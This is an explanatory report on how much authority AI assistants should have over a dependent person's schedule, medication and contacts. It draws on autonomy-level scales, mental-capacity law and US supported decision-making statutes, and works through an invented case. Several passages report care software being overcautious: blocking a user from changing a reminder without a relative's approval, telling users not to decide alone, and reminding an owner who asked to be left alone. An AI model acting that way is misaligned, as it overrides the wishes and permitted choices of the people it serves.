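# Graded decision authority for AI systems that manage a dependent person's schedule, medication and contacts

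## What these systems do and whom they serve

Millions of adults need help to get through the day. Some have dementia, a loss of memory and thinking caused by Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions. Others grew up with an intellectual disability, or have a brain injury from an accident or stroke that makes it hard to plan or remember. A *dependent person* is an adult who relies on other people, or on a system, to run part of daily life. The term covers both a woman who needs a reminder to take her evening tablets and a man who needs someone to guide his hand while he brushes his teeth. It implies nothing about whether either of them can make decisions.

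Relatives and paid staff still do most of the work of managing a dependent person's schedule, medication and contacts, often from a distance. At least a quarter of older adults with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia live alone, according to Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Care*, and their adult children spend much of their time coordinating a parent's day remotely. Software has begun to take over parts of this work. Some systems only give reminders, while others now book and cancel appointments, dispense medication and block contacts. Once a system can act, somebody has to decide how much it may do without asking, and the right amount may differ between booking a haircut and dispensing a blood thinner. *Graded decision authority* means setting that amount by degrees, from only reminding to acting alone and reporting afterwards, separately for schedule, medication and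 contacts.

### The day's plan

Most of these products start with reminders. In a guide for dementia carers written with a British charity, Amazon suggests using its Alexa speakers to remind people about meals, drinks and appointments. The phone app Elli Cares also alerts the family when the person completes or misses a reminder. ElliQ, a talking companion robot for older adults, suggests stretching exercises and gives medication reminders. It costs $250 to start and at least $40 a month (Fortune, 2026), although some public programmes provide it free. One owner told the magazine that he sometimes has to order the device to leave him alone for a while.

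Other systems talk a person through the task itself. Carole Greig, a 71-year-old with dementia who lives alone in London, has spent half a dozen sessions with smart glasses that recognise household objects. Elton (2026) watched her make tea with them for *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*. The voice in the glasses told her when the kettle had boiled and where to find the milk. When she decided to have a biscuit, the voice approved. Greig compared it to "having your own carer living in".

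A reminder doesn't show whether the person acted on it, so some researchers have added a check. *From Checking to Sensemaking* (2025) describes a design in which a caregiver decides which tasks need reminders, writes the reminders, and marks each as high or low priority. The language model GPT-4 then asks the person follow-up questions to find out whether the task was done.

AI-Care, built by Yadav and colleagues, goes further and changes the calendar. A person types or speaks a request. The software identifies the type of request, asks for any missing details, checks the proposed change against its rules, makes the change, confirms it in plain language and logs it for the caregiver to review. Medication and allergy records are stored separately. Caregivers control these records, and neither the software nor the person using it can edit them. This prevents a misheard sentence from altering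 a medication record, but it also means that a woman who knows her doctor stopped a tablet last week cannot correct the list herself.

The evidence for AI-Care is thin so far. Four women with mild to moderate dementia, average age 84, each tried three tasks: adding a to-do item, adding a calendar entry and checking an allergy list. They found it trustworthy, and all four wanted it. But the researchers chose the tasks, and the women used AI-Care separately from the caregiving platform it belongs to, so it is still unclear how well it would work at home on a difficult day.

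General-purpose assistants already do far more than this, with fewer restrictions. Amazon advertises that Alexa+, its newer assistant, sends emails, orders groceries and books restaurants, taxis and spa visits. According to Newsroom America, Google began releasing a mode for its Gemini assistant in November 2026 that phones businesses and completes purchases under a spending cap. Both companies sell to the general public, so people with dementia can use these products too.

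Clinics are also automating their side of patients' calls. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's agents can now handle calls to a clinic on their own, at any hour, and deal with several requests in one conversation. An Amazon director said health systems report that up to 60 percent of such calls concern routine matters like bookings and refills. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) describes the view of Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, who expects patients to start using their own agents, which hospitals will have to block or pre-empt by building theirs. Software at both ends of a call could then reschedule an appointment with no human on the line. A mistake is not easy to undo, because Americans in large cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, according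 to a 2025 survey cited by Kayser.

### Pills and phone calls

Automatic pill dispensers predate the current wave of AI, but newer ones add recognition and surveillance. The HiDO HomeCare System, for example, holds up to 90 days' supply and reads the drug, dose and schedule from radio tags in the caps of the medicine containers. When a dose is due, it sends a reminder, checks the person's face by camera, releases the pill and films the person taking it. Caregivers and clinicians can receive alerts.

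*A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur, 2026) reports a test of the dispenser, conducted in collaboration with its manufacturer, on 35 pairs of patients and caregivers in a Chicago clinic. The patients had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. Every pair got the machine to dispense at least once, taking an average of one minute and 41 seconds on the first try. The pairs scored its usability at 70.2 out of 100, just above the study's benchmark of 68. The test used vitamin C pills, which nobody swallowed, so it shows only that people at this stage can operate the device with staff and a relative in the room. Trials of whether it helps people take the right medicines at home have barely started. UC Davis' *Treatment Adherence clinical trials* lists two studies of dispensers for people with dementia aged 65 and over, one open and one not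 yet recruiting.

The case for intervening in phone use rests mostly on fraud. Verizon's *Phone scams targeting older Americans are getting harder to spot* cites FBI figures showing that victims over 60 reported losing more than $7.7 billion, an average of more than $38,000 each. Ordinary phones now offer some defence. Tools from Apple and Google can prompt unknown callers to identify themselves before the owner picks up, as ConsumerAffairs' *Call screening apps promise relief from scam calls* explains, and Samsung has a similar setting. The owner turns these on and can turn them off.

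The RAZ Memory Cell Phone, which Verizon sells for people with memory problems, shows large photographs of up to six contacts. A caregiver manages the contact list through a remote app and can block all calls from anyone not on it. This will stop many swindlers, but it will also stop an old neighbour, a new friend, or a cousin the caregiver has quarrelled with, and the person holding the phone may never learn that they called.

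Other products make contact easier or simulate it. Alexa's Drop In feature works like an intercom, instantly opening a two-way conversation with contacts who have permission. ElliQ helps its owner reach designated relatives. The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025) describes an app that ElliQ's maker has since added so that family caregivers can manage care remotely. A South Korean app imitates relatives' voices to comfort people with dementia and relieve their caregivers. Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* notes safety concerns about this practice.

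Green (2026) reports in *How useful is AI for older adults?* that AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that some products for ageing at home fall short because they are complicated to set up, have unclear instructions or do not suit the house. Someone usually has to install the product, and that person tends to choose the settings too.

### What parents want after their own deaths

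Many adults with intellectual disability rely on a parent to manage their schedule, medication and contacts, and the parent will probably die first. For *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 parents from 13 families whose adult children were preparing to move into semi-independent housing. The parents' average age was 66, and their children's was 32. Seven of the 13 adult children had difficulty speaking, and six could read only a little.

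The parents most feared that their own knowledge would be lost. One described a support worker who took six months to work out that the parent's son was left-handed, although the parent had told her at the start. That parent wanted an AI system to keep such information in one place, teach it to each new staff member, and drop the prompts for steps the son had already learned. Others wanted smaller things, such as a voice to talk a son through making oatmeal, a weather display with pictures instead of temperatures, and a floor sensor to show when he was out of bed. Tyshka and colleagues conclude that such systems should start learning while the parents are still there to demonstrate a routine and explain the reasons for it.

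The parents did not want technology to replace people during illness or grief. They worried about constant scrutiny and expected protection from exploitation. Many wanted devices kept out of bedrooms and bathrooms, which is hard to reconcile with using a sensor to detect when someone gets out of bed.

The parents' own practice was already graded by task. They preferred doing things with their children to doing things for them, but they took over scheduling, transport and money entirely. One parent was relaxed about errors in daily tasks: "if he makes a mistake, who cares?" That parent's son had learned to take his medicine by himself, then one day decided to stop. Nobody knew until a doctor found dangerously high laboratory results at a check-up. The family now watches him take it every day.

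Another parent said they hadn't known their son could cook a pizza in the oven until he did it. This raises a concern about systems that rely on parents' knowledge, because they would also record parents' mistaken beliefs about what their children cannot do. Tyshka and colleagues interviewed none of the dependent adults themselves, a limitation they acknowledge and intend to correct. They leave open who would own the recorded knowledge and how anyone would fix errors in it.

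### Needing help and being able to decide

A task, such as cooking a pizza, calls for a different kind of help from a decision, such as whether to stop a medicine. Needing help to do something does not mean that a person can't decide about it. A man who cannot read a bus timetable can know exactly whom he wants to visit. A woman who forgets her tablets every evening may still be able to explain, if asked, why she would rather put up with the symptoms than the side effects.

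*Mental capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to choose who comes to lunch but unable to weigh up the sale of a house. The same person may manage a decision after a good night's sleep but not during an infection. A diagnosis or a memory test score therefore cannot establish whether someone has capacity for a given decision.

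The dispenser study illustrates how people can need help with their pills and still have the authority to decide for themselves. Its participants were people known to have difficulty managing pills, yet each personally gave written consent to take part. Staff explained the aims and risks, then used the "teach-back" method, asking people to repeat what they had heard in their own words, to confirm that they had understood. Basapur excluded anyone whose cognitive deficits might have compromised safety or useful feedback, so this evidence concerns milder dementia.

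*Legal capacity*, by contrast, is the standing to hold rights and to have one's decisions recognised by law. A person can fully understand a decision, yet a bank or hospital may not act on it because a court has given someone else the power to decide. The UN disability convention recognises this standing for disabled people on an equal basis with others.

Several kinds of helper may be involved in a dependent person's care, and their powers differ. A *supporter* is someone the person chooses to help them understand, weigh and communicate a decision that remains their own. A *guardian*, called a deputy or conservator in some countries, usually gets power from a court and can decide in the person's place within the limits of the order. A *power of attorney* is a document in which a person, while still able to, appoints somebody to act for them on money, health care or both. A "lasting" or "durable"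 one stays in force after the person loses capacity, and in many places an attorney for health care may decide only when the person cannot make the decision in question. Holding the document does not by itself remove the signer's say in decisions. Being the person's daughter or having the password to the caregiver app does not confer any of these powers.

### Maria

Maria, an invented case, is 79, has mild to moderate dementia and lives alone. An AI assistant keeps her calendar, runs her pill dispenser and screens her calls. She takes eight medicines, including donepezil, which treats the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, and a blood thinner. Missing doses of the blood thinner can let a clot form, and doubling them can cause bleeding. Her daughter holds a power of attorney and distrusts a friend whom Maria often phones.

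A clinic's booking system sends a request to move a dependent person's check-up to an afternoon the following week, when her calendar is free. May the AI assistant that manages her schedule accept the change without asking her?

That evening the dispenser releases Maria's blood thinner, and she pushes it away and says she does not want it. Should the assistant do nothing, or tell somebody?

The next day the daughter adds the friend's number to the blocked list without Maria's knowledge or agreement. When the friend rings, should the assistant put the call through?

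## A scale of authority, from reminding to acting alone

In each of Maria's three cases, someone has to decide how much the assistant may do without asking. Engineers have graded such permission since the 1970s, and the scales now used for AI agents derive from their work. They didn't design their scales for someone like Maria, so the scales need some changes before they apply to her.

### From undersea robots to software agents

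Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and robot arms that people steer remotely under water. Computers of the time couldn't do this work alone, but they could take over pieces of it, such as unscrewing a nut once the operator had put the gripper in place. The two engineers set out ten ways of dividing a job between human and computer. In the condensed wording that later became standard, they are roughly these:

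1. The computer offers no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
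10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for Maria, because the system no longer waits for the human's approval and instead acts unless the human objects in time.

A single number for a system's authority can hide differences between the parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a job into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and graded the automation of each from low to high. When the clinic asks to move Maria's check-up, her assistant reads the request, compares it with her calendar, picks an answer and sends it. It could do the reading and comparing by itself and leave the answer to her. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new coordination work. A daughter who used to ring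 the clinic may now spend the time checking what the software arranged.

The car industry has its own levels of driving automation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites as evidence that such a scale can anchor regulation. For software agents, that framework adopts five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. These levels describe the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with one request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

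- An *operator* plans and runs the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand.
- A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, divides the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time.
- A *consultant* comments and states preferences, but the agent does the planning and most of the work.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step signed off.
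- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

They mainly argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and can choose it separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's allowed level reflects how much accountability an organisation will accept for it. The human's part runs from "hands on" at the lowest level to "mind off" at the highest.

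Companies have made this choice very differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on the five-role scale as they stood at the end of 2025. With ordinary chat assistants, the user's role was between operator and consultant. With browser agents, the user was an approver or observer, and two of the five browser agents gave the user no way to step in once a task had begun. An assistant could also answer questions and act on websites from the same chat window, so people might not foresee which requests would have real consequences.

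Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make the chosen level visible. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run private tests and, if satisfied, certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a specific set of tools in a specific setting. A new tool or setting would require renewal. In one proposed test, the agent first attempts its tasks with no help. Testers then add human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

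### Maria as the user

This works only if the human can judge what the machine proposes. The operator of an undersea arm is trained and on duty, but a dependent person may not always be able to judge a proposal. Suppose the assistant asks Maria, "The clinic wants to move your check-up to Thursday at three. Shall I accept?" To answer well, she has to recall what the check-up is for and work out how to get there. She might manage this at breakfast but not at nine in the evening.

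Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate cognitive impairment about the conversational AI systems they use, and asked doctors or relatives about 14 more. One woman of 68 with mild impairment had seen a warning that she should leave a matter to her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. A man of 72 with mild impairment couldn't find his medicine. The software asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he remembered step by step. Both had the same severity rating, so a rating alone won't show whether Maria can judge a proposal, which depends partly on how the software asks.

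Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve requests without checking them, which they call rubber-stamping. Maria could do the same out of politeness or confusion. A certificate would not reveal this, because it covers the agent's tools and setting but not the abilities of the person approving. Feng and colleagues also note that an agent needing one simple approval can carry much the same risk as an agent needing none. If Maria says yes to everything, an agent certified for the approver level will behave in her home like one at the observer level.

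Someone also has to notice when the assistant makes a mistake. If it enters the check-up on the wrong Thursday, Maria can spot the error only by remembering the right date. If she senses that something is wrong, she may well blame her own memory. An activity log is little use to a person who doesn't read it or has forgotten it exists. Her daughter could check the log instead, but she would find only what she considers a mistake. She blocked the friend's number herself, so the blocked list looks correct to her.

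The hardest problem is defining "user". Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. By that definition, the user in the first of Maria's cases is arguably the clinic's booking software, and in the last it is her daughter. Maria is the user in neither, although the first case concerns her afternoon and the last concerns her friend. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) raises a related difficulty about workplaces, where the person dealing with an AI may not choose its level of autonomy, benefit from it or answer for the consequences. Families have the same problem. A 71-year-old woman told Meng and colleagues that her son had configured some of her settings and checks what she may turn on. A 70-year-old man handed his phone to his daughter because the software told him not to decide by himself, and she read the screen and told him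 what to do.

### Five levels, and two things a level leaves out

A scale for dependent people can have fewer levels than Sheridan and Verplank's, but it has to record more than Feng and colleagues' does. The five levels here are a new combination of these scales, not an established standard.

1. *Remind*: the system repeats or displays what somebody has already decided.
2. *Advise*: the system recommends an option and the person acts.
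3. *Act on approval*: the system prepares an action and carries it out only after a yes.
4. *Act unless stopped*: the system announces an action and carries it out if nobody objects in time.
5. *Act and report*: the system acts within limits that somebody set in advance, and reports afterwards.

Level 2 covers Sheridan and Verplank's second to fourth steps, and levels 3, 4 and 5 correspond to their fifth, sixth and seventh. Their last three steps have no counterpart here because neither Maria nor her family can contest what a system did if it reports only on request, at its own discretion or never. Reminding has its own level because much of the help that people with memory loss receive takes that form. Feng and colleagues number their levels differently, placing the approver fourth, whereas approval comes at level 3 here.

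A level doesn't show whose approval is needed, which may be the person's, a caregiver's or nobody's. A 60-year-old man with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that he had tried to change the time of a reminder. He thought he could just press the button, but the software required a family member to confirm and wouldn't continue without a second person's face in front of the camera. This is level 3 because the software acted only with approval, even though the approval had to come from someone else. Meng and colleagues count such checks as a form of accessibility, because they let an activity continue safely when doing it alone would be difficult. Whether this check was excessive depends on the reminder, since a second person's confirmation makes more sense for a blood thinner than for a television programme.

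In the design Medda and Gong (2026) propose in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, an action that needs approval can't proceed without a record of who approved it, in what role, for what purpose and when the approval expires. They add that a relative does not gain authority merely by being available. Which relatives do have authority is a legal question, covered in a later section.

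A level also doesn't show whether an action is an *override*, meaning any action against the person's present wishes, whatever its level and whoever orders it. Suppose Maria wants to go out one evening and her daughter presses a button that locks the front door. Because the daughter made the decision, her role is operator, the lowest level on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the lock is at level 3 at most on the scale here. But Maria is still shut in her home. A hall light that turns itself on when she gets up at night and logs the time runs at level 5. A family that looked only at the level would approve the lock and worry about the light, even though the light doesn't limit Maria's freedom if she is happy with it.

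A system can override a person's wishes even at level 1. If the companion robot ElliQ kept reminding the owner who had ordered it to leave him alone, that would be a small override. Blocking the friend's number is a much larger one. Maria often phones this friend, so the block goes against Maria's wishes, even though nobody asked her.

Both additions shift attention from the machine's autonomy to the person's. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, describes four dimensions of the latter, building on an earlier review by the design researcher Miso Kim:

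- *Decision-making autonomy* is the freedom to make informed choices, such as whether to accept the clinic's new time.
- *Goal-oriented autonomy* is the ability to use the system for one's own ends, which for Maria might mean staying in touch with her friend.
- *Control autonomy* is the power to configure the system. Older adults in the studies An reviews wanted to be able to disable features like unprompted exercise reminders, to turn a device off, and to decide who receives their data.
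- *Social responsibility autonomy* concerns using the system responsibly among other people, for example in the shared rooms of a nursing home. An found no studies of conversational agents for older adults' health that explicitly addressed it.

The man who couldn't change his reminder lost control autonomy to a relative. Maria, behind her locked door, loses the freedom to decide and the means to pursue her own ends. But a high level of authority need not reduce any of the four kinds of autonomy. On a feminist account that An cites, people can exercise autonomy by handing a task to somebody who carries out their decision. If Maria is tired of arranging taxis and tells the assistant to handle them, she has chosen level 5.

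The table gives one action for each level in each domain. In every entry, any approval or limits come from Maria, and she has not objected, so none of the actions is an override.

| Level | Schedule | Medication | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remind | Shows today's check-up on the kitchen screen | Says that the evening tablets are due | Reminds her that she planned to ring her friend at four |
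| 2. Advise | Suggests an earlier bus to the clinic | Suggests asking the pharmacist before she takes a new cough syrup | Warns that a caller may be a swindler and suggests not answering |
| 3. Act on approval | Accepts the clinic's new time once she says yes | Asks the pharmacist to ring her about dizziness once she says yes | Adds a new neighbour to her contacts once she says yes |
| 4. Act unless stopped | Announces that it will move a haircut that clashes with lunch, and moves it unless she objects | Announces that it will request next month's tablets tomorrow, and does so unless she objects | Announces that it will text her daughter that she is home, and does so unless she objects |
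| 5. Act and report | Replaces a cancelled taxi within a price limit, then tells her | Releases each dose at the prescribed hour and logs it | Rejects calls from known fraud numbers and lists them for her each evening |

Authority levels apply to actions, not devices. When the dispenser releases Maria's blood thinner on time, it acts at level 5, but that authority covers only the release. Maria decides whether to swallow the pill. If she pushes it away, the assistant needs separate authority to try to persuade her or to tell her daughter.

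### Why one setting isn't enough

Giving Maria's assistant one level for everything would be simpler, but no single level suits both pills and haircuts. If the family chose level 5 because haircuts are harmless, the assistant could also change her pills without asking. Level 3 would guard against that, but the assistant would then ask her about taxis and haircuts all day, and by evening she might agree to anything. People in Meng and colleagues' study found it tiring when software kept asking for their participation without adjusting to their fatigue.

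*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. A second dose of blood thinner is no easier to undo if Maria, her daughter and her doctor all agreed to it. Reversibility also varies within a single domain. Maria can probably rebook a haircut for the same week, but if she gives up a clinic appointment, she may wait several weeks for another. She therefore needs authority levels for narrower kinds of decision than schedule, medication and contacts.

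Some designers already separate decisions this way. The AI-Care assistant built by Yadav and colleagues changes calendar entries by itself but makes no medical or treatment decisions.

Medda and Gong sort actions into five classes. An agent may record events, make suggestions, and take reversible steps that somebody authorised beforehand. It needs a named human's approval to share a summary or start a professional review. It may never diagnose, alter medication, restrain someone or deny them a service, and the software has no tool for any of these. They tested the design on 18 scripted scenarios, including one where permission to contact the family had been withdrawn, and it handled all 18 correctly. When they removed the component that checks the rules, the software made five forbidden calls. They wrote the scenarios themselves and used simulated tools and no patient data, so the result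 shows that software can enforce such limits, but not that the limits are well chosen. Blocking a friend's number, for instance, is easy to reverse and could be treated as a routine step if nobody had recorded what Maria wants.

General-purpose agents would be even less likely to catch a daughter cutting Maria off from a friend. Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents which ask for approval do so only at high-risk steps like logging in and paying, and the daughter can block the friend without doing either.

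Separate levels do have drawbacks. Somebody has to set them all, and Maria has to live with an assistant that asks about some things and not others. Families already struggle to set up simpler products. A short list of common decisions with cautious defaults would reduce the work, as would having the assistant say plainly what it is about to do before each action. Someone would also need to revisit the settings. In Meng and colleagues' study, almost everyone with mild impairment and many with moderate impairment ran into tensions with features meant to protect them, which suggests that designers often start too strict for people at Maria's stage.

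### When nobody objects

Level 4 is convenient because Maria doesn't have to answer, but it treats her silence as permission. An undersea operator who lets a veto period run out has probably read the display and seen nothing wrong. But Maria may not have heard or understood the announcement. She may have meant to object and forgotten, or told a visitor that she didn't want the change and assumed that settled it.

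An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance beforehand that Maria would welcome a change, and that she never objects to a change she likes. If she would stop nine out of ten unwelcome changes in time, her silence makes it 91 percent likely that she welcomes the change, compared with only 59 percent if she would stop three out of ten. Under these assumptions, the probability is 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the share of unwelcome changes she would stop in time.

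Medda and Gong build a similar caution into their software, which treats sending a message, having someone acknowledge it and resolving the problem as three different things, and never counts a missing reply as success. Their rule is mainly about whether somebody has dealt with a task, but the same reasoning applies to consent.

A person's silence becomes harder to interpret as dementia advances. Meng and colleagues found that conflicts between safety and autonomy were less visible in people with more severe impairment, which they attribute to a reduced ability to notice, describe or resist restrictions rather than to an absence of conflict. Their study could miss such conflicts too, because they directly interviewed only people with mild or moderate impairment and relied on doctors and relatives for accounts of the 11 people with severe impairment.

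A spoken yes is better evidence because it shows that the question reached Maria, but the woman who stopped without understanding could just as easily have agreed without understanding. The assistant can check by asking Maria to say in her own words what is about to change, as clinic staff did when they sought consent for the dispenser study. This check is too much trouble for a haircut, where one phone call can fix a wrong guess and level 4 is good enough. The assistant should wait for an answer before it gives up a clinic appointment or tells her daughter something private, and if no answer comes, it should pass the decision to a named human.

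## Supported decision-making, and whether an AI can be a supporter

When the assistant asks Maria to say in her own words what is about to change, it may find that she hasn't understood and needs help with the decision itself. Somebody could look up the old appointment, explain why the clinic wants to see her, and go through the choices until she can pick one. *Supported decision-making* is an arrangement in which a chosen supporter gives this kind of help and the person makes the decision. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, points out that almost everybody consults others before deciding, and that investment advisers and career counsellors do this work professionally. Legal recognition of such help is new for people with cognitive disabilities, for whom a court might otherwise appoint a guardian.

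### What Article 12 requires

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, makes help with making decisions a right. Under Article 12, everyone has equal legal capacity, and nobody may lose it because of a disability. The United Nations' *From provisions to practice* explains that people can still lose it for reasons that apply to everyone, such as a criminal conviction. Historically, the usual grounds for restricting legal capacity were a diagnosis, the results of a person's earlier decisions, or weak decision-making skills, according to *Supported Decision Making in South America*, and all three could apply to Maria.

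The article's third paragraph obliges states to give disabled people access to the support they may need to use their legal capacity. The support can come from one trusted person or a network, now and then or all the time. The fourth paragraph requires safeguards against abuse. Measures that affect how someone exercises legal capacity must:

- respect the person's rights, will and preferences;
- be free of conflict of interest and undue influence;
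- be proportional and tailored to the person's circumstances;
- last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular review by an independent authority or court.

The UN committee that monitors the convention has specified that support must always be voluntary, must be available whatever a person's income or degree of impairment, and must not depend on a test of mental capacity, according to the summary in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*. The committee also wants states to replace guardianship altogether, which many lawyers and doctors dispute.

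English law gives support a narrower purpose. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat an adult as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help them have failed. In *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, Craigie, Alley and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the convention's approach. In England, support is mainly meant to bring someone's abilities up to the legal threshold, and if it fails, somebody else may decide. Under the convention, a supporter can supply the missing skills, and the person's will and preferences are enough.

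Suppose Maria can't keep two dates in mind long enough to compare them. Under the English approach, the assistant might show both on the kitchen screen and see whether she can then choose. Under the convention's approach, a helper could compare them for her, provided that she had made clear she didn't want to miss her friend's visit. This second kind of help would leave more decisions with Maria as her dementia advances, but it also gives the helper more room to steer her. A Scottish review of mental health law, which Craigie and colleagues quote, found no agreed method for working out someone's will and preferences.

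### A supported decision-making agreement, step by step

The United States has not ratified the convention, so individual states have written their own laws. Texas was the first to recognise written agreements between a person and a supporter. Under the Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015), an agreement works like this:

1. An adult with a disability chooses a supporter, without coercion. The law is for people who need help with daily decisions but whom a court would not consider incapacitated.
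2. On a standard form, the person marks yes or no for help with each of three areas: food, clothing and shelter; physical health; and money. They can attach releases that let the supporter see medical or educational records.
3. Both sign in front of a notary or two witnesses, who may be as young as 14.
4. The supporter may then gather information relevant to a decision, explain the options, and help communicate the decision to others. The form includes the sentence "My supporter is not allowed to make decisions for me."
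5. A doctor or bank that receives a copy must rely on it, and is protected from liability for doing so in good faith. Anyone who knows of the agreement and has reason to suspect abuse by the supporter must report it.
6. Either side can end the agreement. It also ends if the state's protective services find that the supporter has abused, neglected or exploited the person, if the supporter is criminally liable for such conduct, or if a guardian takes office.

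Supporters in Texas must act loyally and without self-interest, and must avoid conflicts of interest. These are fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes. Other states differ. Colorado Revised Statutes Section 15-14-801, for example, provides that a supported decision-making agreement creates no fiduciary relationship.

The Kansas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreements Act* (2026) requires supporters to sign under penalty of perjury. They may not exert undue influence, sign for the person they support, or give anyone that person's electronic signature. They may obtain bank statements but not access to online banking. The person remains free to act without the supporter, and nobody may use the agreement as evidence that the person needs a guardian.

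A Kansas agreement ends if the person becomes incapacitated. This may never matter for someone with a stable intellectual disability, but Maria's dementia will probably progress, and her agreement could lapse when she needs it most. British Columbia avoids this problem by letting people with more significant disabilities make a "representation agreement" if they show that they trust their chosen supporters, without having to pass the usual tests of competence.

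Sources disagree on how many US states have followed Texas, mainly because they count different things. *State supported decision making laws and court decisions*, a list last updated in April 2026, counts at least 24 states and the District of Columbia with comprehensive laws on supported decision-making agreements, and at least 40 states and the District with legislation that mentions supported decision-making at all. The larger group includes states where courts must consider supported decision-making before appointing a guardian, and others, like Ohio and Georgia, where it appears only in a law against discrimination in organ transplants. In December 2025, the Kansas Judicial Council noted that the state's new guardianship law addressed supported decision-making but that no specific statute existed. Kansas joined the states with comprehensive laws four months later.

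Older counts are lower, and one from late 2024 included eighteen states and the District with specific statutes. Utah, New Mexico and Hawaii passed theirs in 2025 and Kansas in 2026, which brings the total to 22 states plus the District, so this count and the newer one must also differ on which laws qualify.

### Could the assistant sign?

In Texas, a supporter must be an adult, defined as an individual aged 18 or over, or a minor with an adult's legal rights. Maria's assistant is not an individual, so it can't be her supporter. Kansas law defines "person" broadly enough to include corporations but requires every supporter to be an adult, so the assistant can't be her supporter there either.

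The Delaware Code's *Supported Decision-Making Act* appears to allow a wider range of supporters. It defines a supporter as a "person", which can mean a corporation or any other commercial entity. Read literally, this might let the company that runs Maria's assistant sign as her supporter, though not the software itself. But the Act generally disqualifies anyone who is paid to provide support services other than supported decision-making directly to the person being supported. Those services include care planning and help with electronic communication, so a company that Maria pays to keep her calendar and screen her calls would probably be excluded.

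Colorado, by contrast, defines a supporter by their relationship with the adult. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-075* (2021) defines a supporter as a person whom the adult trusts and who understands the adult's desires and personal values. A guardianship bill in the Colorado General Assembly listed "appropriate technological assistance" and supported decision-making as separate items.

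Lawmakers could widen these definitions, but the other rules are written for supporters who can be punished. A Kansas supporter who breaks the Act to take a dependent adult's money can go to prison, a threat that cannot deter software. Kansas also protects supporters who act in good faith from being sued over decisions they helped with. If its lawmakers let companies be supporters without changing that rule, the maker of a faulty assistant would get the same protection.

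Maria can still use an assistant as part of her support. Article 12 requires access to support and does not limit it to human help. Her friend could sign as her supporter and use the assistant to find and explain records. Texas law would still require the friend to keep those records confidential, including by preventing unauthorised access. Uploading Maria's medical history to a general-purpose chatbot could breach that duty.

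### Which parts of the job an AI can do

The three tasks in the Texas form roughly match the first three levels of authority. The table applies them to the clinic's request to move Maria's check-up.

| Supporter's task | Level | What the assistant could do | How it could overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | 1. Remind | Show the old date, the proposed date and the reason for the visit | Collect records unrelated to the check-up |
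| Explain the options | 2. Advise | Explain that refusing could mean a longer wait, and suggest a choice if she wants one | Leave out an option, or make one sound dangerous |
| Help communicate the decision | 3. Act on approval | Send the clinic the answer she has given | Answer on a guess, or sign a form in her name |

An AI is best suited to gathering information. It can search years of appointments in seconds, repeat an explanation as often as Maria needs at any hour, and show her where each fact came from. It can also be wrong, and a mistake at this stage affects everything that follows. If the calendar lists the check-up as an eye test, Maria may make a decision that would be sensible for an eye test but not for the check-up.

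Recommending an option is less clearly a form of support. Colorado defines assistance as helping someone weigh the pros and cons and understand the possible outcomes, which may not include making a recommendation. But people who use support often want an opinion. Kohn quotes Elyn Saks, a professor with schizophrenia, who was near the end of a 15-day emergency stay in hospital and thought she should contest being kept there. Her father, a lawyer, urged her to stay voluntarily, because otherwise she would probably have to report a commitment on every application to practise law. "He was exactly right," Saks wrote. His advice was useful because he knew both the rules and what his daughter hoped to do with her life. An AI assistant might have better information about the rules than he did, but still lack information about the person's hopes unless somebody had provided it.

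The assistant is supporting Maria's decision only if the answer it sends to the clinic is her own. If her daughter accepts the new appointment time for her, the assistant is carrying out the daughter's decision.

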